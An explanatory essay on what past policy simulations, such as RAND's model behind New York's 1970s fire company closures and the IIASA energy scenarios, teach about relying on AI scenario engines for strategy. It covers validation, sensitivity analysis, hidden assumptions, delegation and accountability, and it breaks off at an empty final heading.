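# Lessons of Past Policy by Simulation for Handing Strategy to AI Scenario Engines

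## Simulation models, scenarios and AI scenario engines

A simulation model is a set of equations or rules run on a computer to work out what would follow from given starting conditions and choices. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists first used them in science directly after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Since the 1960s, governments, armed services and banks have also used them to choose policy, such as which fire companies to close, which livestock to slaughter and how much risk a trading desk may carry.

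An AI scenario engine is an AI system that does more of the work than a simulation model. It generates possible futures or courses of action, estimates their results and ranks them for a decision-maker. (In military usage, a course of action is a concrete plan offered as one of several options.) Armed forces have tried out such systems, and companies have begun to use them for advice on strategy. Their record is short compared with that of the older simulation models, and investigators have re-examined several decisions based on those models.

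### A small model

An imaginary town floods and can afford only one defence, either a wall along the river or a reservoir upstream that holds back part of the flow. The two cost the same.

The town's engineer builds a model. Its inputs describe the case being studied: how often floods of different sizes come, how high the wall would stand, and how much water the reservoir would hold. Its parameters are numbers fixed inside the rules, such as the roughness of the riverbed or the repair bill for a house with half a metre of water in it. The rules convert a river flow into a water level, compare that level with the defence, convert any depth of water in the streets into a repair bill, and multiply each bill by the yearly chance of that flood. The output is the average damage per year.

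| Flood | Chance in a year | Damage, no defence | Damage, wall | Damage, reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | £1m | none | none |
| Medium | 2% | £10m | none | £5m |
| Large | 0.5% | £40m | £40m | £14m |
| Average per year | | £500,000 | £200,000 | £170,000 |

The wall keeps out every flood except the large one, which flows over it, while the reservoir makes every flood less severe. On these figures, the reservoir saves £330,000 a year and the wall £300,000, so the reservoir ranks first.

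### Scenarios and forecasts

The percentages in the table are forecasts, because they state how likely something is. A scenario describes a possible future, worked out from assumptions, with no likelihood attached. One might begin, "Suppose that by 2060 winter storms arrive in pairs, a few days apart." The council can ask what each defence would do in that future without estimating how probable it is. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, makes the same distinction. It defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible picture of a possible future, and treats a projection as a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

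People planned with scenarios long before they used AI to do it. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took up the practice in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell followed in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). Planners usually write a small set of contrasting futures and prepare for each. Shell's scenarios ranged from no crisis to oil producers restricting supply, so its managers had already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

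The same model can serve different purposes, and readers sometimes judge its results by the wrong one. Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? – A Rebuttal*, listed three uses of mathematical models: predicting from a known law of nature, extending economic trends a few years ahead, and keeping each of several conceivable futures internally consistent. They complained that a critic had judged their energy study, which was of the third kind, as if it were one of the others. A reader may make the same mistake in good faith, because the figures look alike in all three cases.

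The distinction is also harder to maintain when choosing between options. If the council averages the damage over three scenarios, it gives each a weight of one third, whether or not anyone meant to. Hankin, Sampson and colleagues (2023) studied real flood projects and found that assumptions about how the climate will change affect both the economic case for a project and its priority.

### Validation and sensitivity analysis

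Validation means checking a model against evidence not used to build it. For example, an engineer might set a flood model's parameters from two past floods, run it on a third, and compare the computed depths with the tidemarks on the houses. This differs from verification, which checks only whether the program calculates as intended. Officials often use "validation" more widely. In *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's standard guide to checking analysis in UK government, it means that the analysis suits the use its readers will make of it.

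The check has limits even when the engineer does it well. Nobody can measure a reservoir's effect on a flood before it is built, and the river may not have produced a large flood since records began. Such gaps are common because people tend to use simulation where observations are scarce. In 1994, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected to calling a model "validated". They argued that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that the word can give people more confidence in a model than the comparison justifies.

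Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs within their plausible range to see how much the result changes. Suppose the medium flood has a yearly chance of 3% instead of 2%. A few decades of river records could hardly show which figure is right, but at 3% the wall saves £400,000 a year and the reservoir £380,000, so the wall now ranks first. Some other changes don't affect the ranking. The Scottish Government's *Flood protection appraisals* advises analysts to vary the water level at which damage begins, because many schemes depend on it. If the town's doorsteps are higher than the engineer thought, so that small floods do no harm, each defence loses £100,000 of its yearly benefit. The reservoir still saves more than the wall, but neither may now be worth its cost.

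Changing inputs one at a time misses their combined effects, a weakness that *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) points out for models of living systems. For example, neither paired storms nor a reservoir that takes more than a day to drain does much harm alone, but when they occur together, the second storm arrives while the reservoir is still full. A global sensitivity analysis can catch such combinations because it varies all the inputs at once, though it sometimes includes combinations that could not occur.

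*Five ways to make models serve society*, by Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, describes such an analysis of how much farmland the world will irrigate. When three of them varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the relation between the two at the same time, the estimates ranged more than fivefold. The test is only as good as the ranges chosen for the inputs. Many English flood projects include sensitivity tests, but the *Short Review Flood Appraisal Modelling Practice* found that modellers did not always base the ranges on how far they could trust the model.

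### The four steps of an AI scenario engine

Somebody has to frame the question before any computing starts. In the town, people did this by asking for a choice between a wall and a reservoir, and by counting repair bills but not lost trade. An engine that accepts a plain-language request, such as "how should we reduce flood damage?", has to settle the time span, the objective and the meaning of "damage" wherever the user left them open. Some engines leave more of this to people. Polyscene, a system for writing scenarios about wars and shipping (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), requires an analyst to define which events can happen and which outcomes matter. Its settings are detailed enough to specify that two countries count as being at war at the start if a week's news shows each using force against the other at least 280 times.

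The next step is generating options. A workshop of experts typically produces three to five stories and decides for itself when to stop. Polyscene instead searches every chain of events that its rules permit, up to a maximum length. Starting from 1 January 2021, with six countries and at most five events, it returned eight combinations of wars. These involved five pairs of countries, three of which went on to fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The match is weaker validation than it sounds, because the authors already knew how those years had turned out, and they present it as an illustration, not a test.

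The omissions are more instructive. Polyscene's shipping rules contained no railway, so no scenario for the Panama Canal could move cargo across by rail, as the shipping company Maersk did in 2024. Scenarios were also limited to five events, too few for a factory to run out of parts, so the Suez scenarios missed the production stops that followed the Red Sea attacks. These futures were missing because of the limits on vocabulary and search, not because anyone had ruled them out.

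The next step is estimating results. The town's engineer chose the model, ran it and knew roughly what was in it. An AI scenario engine either runs that kind of model or produces the results some other way, and the user may not be able to tell which.

The last step, ranking, requires a criterion. The reservoir ranks first on average damage, but the wall ranks first on how often the streets flood, at one year in 200 compared with one in 40. Councillors used to debate the choice of criterion openly, whereas a ranked list already has one built in. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, an earlier system, ranks its plans by likelihood, using analysts' estimates. Abdelwahed and colleagues left ranking out of Polyscene to avoid favouring familiar futures, so it performs only the first three steps. Ranking also brings the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of the top-ranked option.

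### Simulated and imagined consequences

One kind of AI scenario engine runs a conventional simulation. For example, the AI proposes raising a flood wall by half a metre, a flood model computes the damage, and a hydrologist can inspect the model's rules and dispute them. In the other kind, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) predicts the consequences itself, writing out step by step what would probably happen. This kind has no list of rules to inspect. Both kinds plan the same way. The system simulates candidate plans in a model, compares the outcomes and picks the most promising plan, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes.

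A middle way is to have a language model write the programs that run the simulation. *TESS* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, does this with a short program for each type of action, such as opening or walking, and a second program to check whether the action is possible. The language model may still get a rule wrong, but the rule is written down and gives the same answer each time.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how much less accurately language models predict outcomes when they don't know the other actors' moves. They used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. A rules program can compute the true result of any move. A language model that they had trained on records of past games predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1%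 of the time when it had every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when it had only one player's orders, which is all a real player has. The much larger GPT-6-Sol, without that training, fell from 40.5% to 7.5%.

They then had a program plan inside the trained models and replayed its orders under the real rules. When the models had to predict the opponents' moves, the plans succeeded more often in the models than in the replay. Giving the program more candidate moves raised the predicted gain from the move it chose, but not the actual gain.

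The experiment covers a single board game against opponents with a fixed style of play, so its percentages will not carry over to a war or a market. The difficulty lay mostly in guessing what other people would do, which is probably hard there too. A conventional war simulation has the same problem, because its rule for the enemy's behaviour may be just as wrong. But that rule is written down, so a critic can find it and change it.

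### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a choice, and it has three degrees. In the lightest, the output is one input among several. For example, the councillors read the flood model's ranking alongside a survey of residents and a builder's advice. In the second, the output is the default, but people may override it, so the council builds the top-ranked scheme unless a member records a reason not to. In the heaviest, the output is the decision, as when a grant formula releases money only for the top-ranked scheme.

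The official degree of delegation can differ from the real one. If nobody ever overrides a system's default, that default is in effect the decision. Override rates need careful interpretation, however, because people also follow a system that is usually right. The Government Analysis Function says an analysis needs less checking when it is one part of a broad body of evidence, and more when the decision depends on it alone. An organisation that underestimates how far it has delegated will therefore check too little.

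### Three questions for every case

Users are overconfident when they trust a result more than the model's record or the result's sensitivity to uncertain inputs justifies. The town would be overconfident if it treated the reservoir's £30,000 lead as settled, because a change of one percentage point in the estimate for one flood would reverse it.

A hidden assumption is an input, omission or rule that decides a model's result without its users knowing. The town's table, for example, assumes that the reservoir is empty when each flood arrives. If the reservoir is already full in one flood out of ten, and so provides no protection, its yearly saving drops to £297,000 and the wall ranks first. Saltelli and colleagues mention a stranger case from a real model, a British transport model that depends on a guess at the number of passengers in each car three decades from now. A hidden assumption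 can be correct, but its users are then relying on luck.

An accountability gap exists when somebody made a harmful decision and no person or body can be made to explain and answer for it. Saltelli and colleagues observe that large modelling teams can be catastrophically wrong without anyone being held responsible, whereas an engineer has to answer for a bridge that falls. British guidance tries to prevent this by naming one accountable person each for commissioning, doing, checking and approving the analysis.

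### Why these cases

The historical cases are New York's closure of fire companies, a global energy study, a KGB model of the risk of nuclear attack, British epidemic models, bank risk models and traffic forecasts. In each, a model bore on high-stakes decisions, and outsiders later obtained enough of the figures or documents to see how it had worked. The cases come from different fields and political systems, so a pattern they share is less likely to reflect the habits of one profession.

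The cases are also mostly well-known failures, which biases the sample, because successes such as a flood wall that stood don't lead to inquiries. The list leaves out weather forecasting, perhaps the most successful use of simulation in public life. Forecasters have tested their models against reality millions of times, and pilots and fishermen rely on the forecasts every day. The cases can show how reliance on a model goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

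## New York's fire company closures and the RAND simulation, 1968–1976

In January 1968, New York City hired the RAND Corporation to help its fire department, which was falling behind. According to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), alarms had nearly doubled in five years, from 116,000 to 227,000, while the department's resources had barely grown. Some fire companies (a company is one crew and its vehicle) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, almost one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration and RAND set up a joint research body, the New York City-RAND Institute, and Kolesar was among the academics who joined its Fire Project. RAND's first assignment was the overloaded alarm system, but the team soon persuaded the department to let them also study where to station companies and how many to send to each alarm.

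### The simulation and the square-root law

The team began with a simulation because testing new rules on real fires would have been expensive or dangerous. RAND's *Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1973) describes its three parts. An incident generator produced a stream of alarms, though analysts could feed in real ones instead. The simulation itself sent companies to each alarm under a chosen set of rules. A third program calculated the delays, each company's workload and the coverage left for the next alarm. An analyst could run the same evening twice, with one company fewer the second time, and compare the results.

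The simulation solved at least one puzzle. In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve the older company's work. A year later, Engine 82 was still the busiest in the city and Engine 85 was second. The rules called for three engines at every alarm, but at busy times dispatchers often had only one to send. The new company therefore spent much of its time as an unneeded second or third engine at rubbish fires and false alarms. RAND's remedy, "adaptive response", was to send fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor. The RAND reports that explain this appear in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's long rebuttal of the project's critics. Wolfe is a relative of John O'Hagan, who ran the department as chief and later as commissioner.

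For the larger question of how many companies each area needed, the team turned to a much simpler formula, the square-root law:

average distance to an alarm = c × √(A ÷ (N − b))

Here A is the size of the area, N the number of companies stationed in it, b the average number already out on calls, and c a constant. Dividing the distance by a travel speed gives a rough response time.

Suppose two districts of equal size have 16 and 4 companies, all available. Closing one company lengthens the average trip by about 3% in the first district and 15% in the second. If half of the first district's companies are already out, as was typical in the Bronx on a summer evening, the closure there lengthens the trip by 7%, still less than in the second. By this calculation, it is better to close companies in places that have many, and New York had put its companies closest together where large tenement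 fires were most frequent.

In 1974, O'Hagan described to a federal court how the department applied the formula. Staff divided the city into 21 regions, each classed as one of seven types of fire hazard. They used the model to find regions where companies arrived faster than in others of the same type, then calculated how closures would affect distance, time and workload before choosing which companies to close. From 1975 they also used a firehouse-siting model to estimate travel times to every alarm box before and after a closure.

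In *Using simulation to develop and validate analytic models*, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker describe using simulations to check how good an approximation such formulas were. This is a weaker test than validation against outside evidence, because it compares one model with another. The travel times did rest on outside evidence. Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines went, so the team timed them, over some firefighters' objections. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, object that 11 of the 15 timed units worked in Lower Manhattan. An error in speed that was the same everywhere would not change the ranking, but a difference in traffic between districts could. Wolfe reports that GPS data have since confirmed the response-time study.

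### Response time as a stand-in for deaths and damage

A fire department exists to save lives and property, but the formula includes neither. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) openly discussed using "internal" measures, such as delay, as proxies for "global" ones, and treated loss of life as an important but rare event. Fires killed 310 New Yorkers in 1970, the worst year, but those deaths occurred in only 245 of the city's tens of thousands of fires. Closing one company would change the number of deaths too little for anyone to detect, whereas every alarm provides a response time.

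The team assumed that faster arrival would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown", as a 1975 article quoted in Thomson (2012) put it. In a memo from 1972 or 1973, which the Wallaces obtained, Ignall had already asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing damage records with travel distances.

RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) eventually compared the distance fire companies travelled with the severity of fires on arrival, using 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were already serious when the first company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. The proxy was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the effect was modest, and the result was published five years after the first closures. The study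 also covered only the first company to arrive and the state of the fire at that moment.

The proxy measured only the time until a company reached the alarm box. The Wallaces estimate that getting water on the fire took another two to ten minutes, with the longest delays in crowded tenements, so two districts with equal response times could have unequal protection. The hazard types corrected for this only roughly, since one type included both Riverdale, in the Bronx, and East Flatbush, in Brooklyn, which have quite different housing. The formula subtracted busy companies, but it used averages, even for peak hours, so it could not represent the worst nights.

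The siting model's most important omission was the fire service's effect on the number of fires. It took alarm frequencies from past records and assumed that closing a company would not change them. If a badly fought fire empties a building, and the empty building leads to more fires next door, that assumption is wrong and the model leaves out the greatest harm of a closure. The modellers knew that response time was a proxy, but the judges and residents who later heard about their results had much less chance of knowing what it excluded.

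### What the models ranked and what officials decided

In November 1972 the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. It also introduced adaptive response in areas with many fires, where the first response to an alarm might now include two engines instead of three, along with two ladder trucks. The project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, put the savings at over $5 million a year and called the new distribution more equitable. Seven of the thirteen companies were in what Judge Stewart, in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), called ghetto areas. Together, Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant went from 72 engines to 67.

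Green and Kolesar say that the research "played a role" in these decisions, while the Wallaces call the allocation model the sole basis for them. The two accounts agree more about the fiscal crisis. By 1974 the mayor's office was explicitly asking for closures, and analysts used the models to find the closures that would least harm fire protection, as the models measured it. Green and Kolesar count 24 locations closed by 1978 and ten of the companies permanently disbanded. Other totals are higher, partly because companies often moved or re-formed under another number. One ladder company that Flood counts as closed became Ladder 58 at the same address.

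The models did not determine how much the city should cut. RAND's analysts had proposed saving money by matching the number of companies on duty to demand. The department kept the same number on duty around the clock, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. RAND designed several schedules to match the peak, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures* (Rider and Jacobs, 1975) found that wages made up over 95% of the department's spending. Any large saving therefore had to come from pay or staffing.

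### Did the closures feed the fires?

The Wallaces argue that thinner and slower responses after the closures allowed small fires to destroy buildings, that landlords abandoned the buildings nearby, and that both fire and abandonment spread from block to block like a disease. They also allege that the cuts were "planned shrinkage", a deliberate policy of withdrawing services from poor neighbourhoods so that people would leave. Roger Starr, the city's housing commissioner, publicly advocated planned shrinkage in 1976.

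The journalist Joe Flood brought the charge to a wider audience in *The Fires* (2010), with less emphasis on malice. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* summarises the book's explanation as a combination of tight budgets, reformers who trusted rational management, and a reassuring computer model, and criticises Flood for leaving out race. The publisher's summary, Penguin Random House's *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, goes further and blames the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely on the withdrawal of fire protection. Harvard Magazine's *Joe Flood ’04 writes about "The Fires" that nearly claimed New York* (2010) gives the figure as 600,000 homes, almost certainly by mistake.

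The modellers rejected the charge. In 1980 the Wallaces questioned the team's competence in the journal *Management Science*, and *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* dismissed this as a repetition of old allegations, attached to a paper that barely mentioned New York. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still credited the project with high impact. Wolfe replies with figures from the department's annual reports. Her interest in the outcome is obvious, but the numbers are useful:

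| Year | Building fires, whole city | Building fires, Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

Most of the fire problem predated the closures. The city already had more than 47,000 building fires in 1969, when it was still adding companies. By 1976 the total had risen by 20%, and by 28% in the Bronx, which was losing homes over the same period. By 1978 both totals were below their 1969 levels, although the department had not restored most of the lost companies. This decline is hard to explain if the closures were the main cause of the fires. It doesn't rule them out, because the department changed its fire categories in 1977 and a district that has lost many of its buildings has fewer left to burn.

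Wolfe also points out that deaths per building fire were lower in 1972–1978 than in 1958–1971. This cannot rebut the Wallaces' argument, because any extra fires the closures caused would increase the denominator and lower the ratio.

The strongest evidence for another cause is who owned the buildings that burned. The historian Bench Ansfield argues in *Born in Flames* (2025) that landlords burned their own property for the insurance. A federal scheme had made coverage available in poor areas, often for far more than a building's sale price. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book, reports that the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, a fifth of its housing, while public housing hardly burned. Public housing may have been more fire-resistant, but the buildings the city took over from tax-defaulting landlords in the late 1970s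 hardly burned either, and many of those had been ordinary private housing. Fires fell once reforms made arson less profitable.

Nobody knows how much of the burning was arson. The Wallaces say proven cases were always a small proportion. Wolfe cites a fire chief who estimated in 1977 that investigators would have found 25% to 40% of building fires to be deliberate if they had examined them all. The budget crisis weakened the evidence about its effects, because the city cut its fire marshals to 35 in 1975.

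The records show that many closures were in poor districts with frequent fires. The closures probably lengthened some trips and gave neighbouring companies more work. They may well have let some small fires grow large and sped up the loss of housing, but the size of that effect is unknown. Comparing fires before and after the closures cannot isolate their effect, because the department closed companies where fires were already common and reduced crew sizes in 1975, while landlords were abandoning buildings. The evidence does not support the claims that RAND's models caused the burning of the Bronx or that the closures started the wave of fires.

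### A budget decision defended as a calculation

The models also helped the city in court, regardless of how well they predicted harm. In December 1974, residents tried to stop eight closures, arguing that they were racially discriminatory. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), Judge Cannella assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight areas had mostly minority residents, so the city had to show that it had chosen the closures by neutral criteria. The city produced the RAND reports and O'Hagan's statement. Cannella accepted that the choice rested solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and called the geographical pattern of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance". Green and Kolesar confirm that the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits over the closures.

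The judge treated whether to cut fire services as a policy question for the city, and which companies to cut as a technical question that the data had settled. The criterion linking the two questions, equal response times across regions of the same hazard type, received little scrutiny. It reflects one idea of fairness, while keeping companies close to the most frequent fires reflects another. Thomson argues that these aims conflict, because a busy district has short response times as a result of the companies that earlier officials put there. Under the first rule, those short times become a reason to remove the companies.

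The modellers could have made part of this choice visible. In 1976 Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, published a version of the allocation model that required managers to choose a balance between minimising average travel time across a city and equalising travel times among its districts. Jersey City and Tacoma used this version, which still measured only travel time.

Wolfe insists that RAND "was not in the room" when officials made their decisions. This is compatible with O'Hagan's statement to the court, since analysts can supply a ranking and leave the decision to others. O'Hagan announced and ordered the 1974 closures, so the public knew who was responsible. But when residents challenged the decision, he defended it as the result of "objective analysis", so they had to dispute the analysis to dispute the decision.

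Few of those affected had the means to fight the closures. In the 1972 case, the plaintiffs' only evidence about the moves' effects came from a retired fire chief, who had no statistics to support it. The Wallaces report that some integrated neighbourhoods later recruited experts to fight closures, and that companies in white or integrated middle-class areas often reopened. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some of the considerations behind the closures were "overtly political".

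## The IIASA energy scenarios, 1973–1984

In 1973, the year of the first oil shock, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna began modelling the world's energy supply for the next half-century. The institute brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to study shared problems, and more than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part in the energy project. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, conservatively estimated the effort at over 225 person-years and the research budget at about $6.5 million. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, put the cost nearer $10 million.

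The main result, IIASA's *Energy in a Finite World*, appeared in 1981. Wolf Häfele, who led the programme, wanted it to supply the facts that any energy policy would have to respect, and left out political and social questions. According to the book, its scenarios were "globally comprehensive and allow for no escape". Häfele publicised several conclusions as "robust", which normally means they would hold despite moderate errors in the assumptions. One was that nuclear power would provide about 23% of the world's energy by 2030, whether economic growth was high or low. Keepin calculated that this would require finishing a large nuclear plant every four to six days for fifty years.

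### Three models in a loop

The team wrote two scenarios for 1980 to 2030, a High one with fast economic growth and a Low one with slower growth. They divided the world into seven regions and used three models for each. The demand model, MEDEE-2, estimated energy needs from population, economic growth and habits such as daily travel. The supply model, MESSAGE, calculated the cheapest way to meet those needs, within limits on how fast countries could mine fuel and build plants. The investment model, IMPACT, then calculated the capital, land, water and labour that the new supply would require. If these requirements were too heavy, the team was supposed to change the growth assumptions and run the models again until all three gave consistent results.

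The full cycle of models never ran. The book acknowledged that the link from the investment model back to economic growth existed only "in theory", although a widely reprinted diagram showed a complete loop. Staff carried results between the other two models by hand and adjusted the assumptions as they went. Wynne distinguishes this from true iteration, in which a fixed rule corrects the inputs. When analysts rerun a model until the result satisfies them, they correct the inputs by their own judgement, and nobody else can repeat the process.

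### Rebuilding the results by hand

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the energy models. He treated them as a black box and compared their inputs with their outputs. However, he also used one intermediate result, the demand for electricity and liquid fuels, so his test covers only the supply side.

Keepin's first case was oil in a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel. The input files divided the region's oil into three price classes and set a maximum output for each five-year period. Keepin assumed producers would always pump the maximum and use up the cheapest class before starting on the next. That class held 17.48 terawatt-years of oil (a terawatt-year is a billion kilowatts running for a year). His running total of production was 16.88 after the 2015 period and 18.18 after the 2020 period, so the cheapest oil ran out in between.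 He graphed this, called the graph a "scenariette", and plotted the models' published results on top, where they fell almost exactly on his lines.

Reproducing the models' coal results took even less work. For the same region's High scenario, he copied out the yearly limits on domestic mining, which rose from 550 gigawatt-years in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015 and then stayed there. The models' printout contained the same eleven numbers.

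For electricity he ranked the sources by cost per kilowatt-year. Hydropower cost $85, the standard light-water reactor $136, the fast breeder reactor $143 and coal about $153. (A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, so it needs little fresh uranium.) He then met the demand from the cheapest source upwards, taking as much of each as its limit allowed. For most technologies, the limit came from a single formula:

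capacity added per year = γ × (capacity added per year in the previous period) + g

Here γ is a growth factor and g is a starting amount. The analysts chose both, along with the year each technology became available. Those three numbers determined most of the breeder's rising curve. The hand-drawn curve matched the published one until 2010. They diverged somewhat after 2015 because the supply model penalized leaving coal plants idle, so the model did have some effect on the result. The fit was also close in North America and in the region covering South Asia and most of Africa, but Keepin examined the remaining regions only briefly.

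### The breeder's 2% advantage

The study held nearly all electricity costs constant for fifty years. The main exception was electricity from light-water reactors, whose cost rose once, from $136 to $146, when a region had used up its cheap uranium and the uranium price went from $66 to $110 per kilogram. In the region that included Western Europe and Japan, this happened in 2005. Electricity from breeders, at $143, had been $7 more expensive than electricity from light-water reactors and was now $3, or about 2%, cheaper. From then on, the supply model built breeders as fast as the limit allowed and phased out the light-water reactors.

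The date of the step depended on the share of uranium that the analysts had entered as cheap, which was 1.6% for Latin America. Keepin calculated that with a share of 8.7%, the step in the Low scenario would move beyond 2030 and the region would never build a breeder.

In the region covering South Asia and most of Africa, cheap uranium lasted past 2030 in the Low scenario, yet breeders still appeared, though at the published costs they should have had almost no role. Keepin eventually found a second kind of coal plant in the computer's input file, with a construction cost of $360 per kilowatt instead of the $550 given in the 570-page technical documentation. This plant was available only for the first 25 years. During that time the model built few light-water reactors, and afterwards breeders helped fill the gap. The lower price may have stood for plants without pollution scrubbers, but it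 was still a hidden assumption.

The study did test higher electricity costs. The team doubled the cost of every source at once and found that demand for electricity fell by only 8%. But doubling every cost left the ranking of sources unchanged, and that ranking determined the mix. In a 1975 report on an early version of the model, IIASA's own researchers had found that one technology's share of supply could range from zero to over 70%, depending on its costs. Keepin found no mention of this result in the later documentation.

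### Why a least-cost program flips

The supply model was a linear program, a method of finding the cheapest combination when costs and limits are all proportional to quantity. An invented example shows why such a program jumps. A country needs 100 units of electricity. Nuclear power costs 100 per unit and coal 102. If N is the number of nuclear units, coal supplies the other 100 − N, and the bill is:

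100 × N + 102 × (100 − N) = 10,200 − 2 × N

Every nuclear unit saves 2, the last as much as the first, so the solution is 100 units of nuclear power and no coal. Suppose nuclear power costs 103 instead. The bill becomes 10,200 + N, every nuclear unit adds 1, and the solution contains no nuclear power. A 3% change in one price has moved the whole country from nuclear to coal, even though keeping nuclear would cost only 1% more. Real power companies rarely behave like this, because costs differ from site to site and few owners want to depend on one fuel.

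Limits on each source reduce the jump:

| Limits (illustrative) | Mix if nuclear costs 100 | Mix if nuclear costs 103 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 nuclear, 0 coal | 0 nuclear, 100 coal |
| At most 60 nuclear, 70 coal | 60 nuclear, 40 coal | 30 nuclear, 70 coal |
| At most 60 nuclear, 45 coal | 60 nuclear, 40 coal | 55 nuclear, 45 coal |

The last row looks stable only because the limits of 60 and 45 leave almost nothing to choose, so whoever set those limits largely determined the answer.

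Much of the IIASA study resembled that last row. Schrattenholzer (1984), who had belonged to the team, explained why in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set*. Around 1977, he recalled, many people doubted whether the world could meet its energy needs. The team therefore raised the supply limits and lowered the demand projections until the two just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization". Finding any workable solution mattered more to them than finding the cheapest. His account largely confirms Keepin's first finding and explains why the team thought it unimportant.

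### The rebuttal

Häfele and Rogner did not dispute that their program flipped. They called this a known feature of linear programs and said the solutions look trivial once found. They mainly replied that Keepin had mistaken the purpose of the models, which was to keep many assumptions consistent across seven regions, not to predict.

They also thought he had overlooked the work behind the figures. There is "nothing easier than a solved problem", they wrote, and gave the coal limits as an example. Australia and South Africa were in the same region as Western Europe, so anyone who carelessly added up the region's coal would have counted theirs as if it lay under Europe. The team had to set separate ceilings with the help of coal experts, then ask how much coal other regions would be willing to export and how much the ports could handle. Keepin could copy the resulting figures quickly because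 others had already spent a long time producing them.

That is a good answer to the charge that the numbers were arbitrary, but a weaker one to the complaint that outsiders couldn't check them. The book called some of its inputs "guesstimates" and explained little about how the team had reached them. If most of the study's knowledge is in the limits, readers needed the reasoning behind those limits more than a description of the models.

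Häfele and Rogner also argued, correctly, that supply limits would often prevent a flip. In their example, the region that included Western Europe and Japan was already mining and importing all the coal it could, so a higher price for nuclear power could not increase its coal supply.

Both sides tested the same changes for North America, which had spare coal. In the Low scenario, Keepin raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal mining by what he said was 7%, then worked out the new mix by hand. Häfele and Rogner put both changes into the actual supply model, which took about five minutes.

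| Electricity in the US and Canada, 2030 (gigawatt-years) | Original Low scenario | Keepin's hand calculation | Häfele and Rogner's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 491 | 0 | 160 |
| Coal | 52 | 543 | 382 |
| Nuclear share of all electricity | 77% | 0% | 25% |

Häfele and Rogner traced the difference to the 7%, which was a total for the whole fifty years. All the extra coal came in the last two five-year periods, so by 2030 the yearly ceiling had risen by almost 40%. Keepin's appendix gives the yearly figures, but his main text mentions only the 7% and describes the changes as small. Over the half-century, his version burned 71% more coal than the original scenario. Even when they entered the higher ceiling, 17 gigawatt-years of nuclear power remained. The episode counts in favour of the models, because a five-minute run exposed a misleading figure in a long hand calculation.

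But the rerun also supports Keepin's larger point. When nuclear power was made 16% more expensive and the coal limit was raised modestly, nuclear power's share still fell from 77% to 25%. A 16% increase was plausible, since Keepin cites a 1982 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency which found that the costs of nuclear plants were rising faster than those of coal plants almost everywhere. The two futures also differed little in cost after the increase, at $718 billion for his all-coal version and $720 billion for the original mix. This was only one region, and the worldwide share of nuclear power would have fallen less. Still, a projection that loses two-thirds of a region's nuclear power under these changes is not robust in the ordinary sense.

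Häfele and Rogner agreed that the cost difference was slight, but favoured the breeder because they expected uranium to last only until 2020 or 2030, or not much longer, if the world used only light-water reactors. They did not want a plan that failed just after the model's final year. This is sensible if the uranium estimates and the expected growth of nuclear power are right. It also means that the team had decided in favour of the breeder before running the supply model, so the model's curves illustrated that conclusion and were not independent evidence for it.

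The IIASA study's defenders believed that the real dispute was between "hard" energy paths, with large power stations and growing supply, and "soft" ones, with small local sources and low demand. They refused to tell people who lived on 0.2 kilowatts each that they could expect no more than 0.6, when North Americans used 10. This is a serious argument about how much energy the world should plan for, but it does not answer Keepin's tests, because Keepin accepted the study's demand figures and took no side on nuclear or solar power.

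### Models as a source of authority

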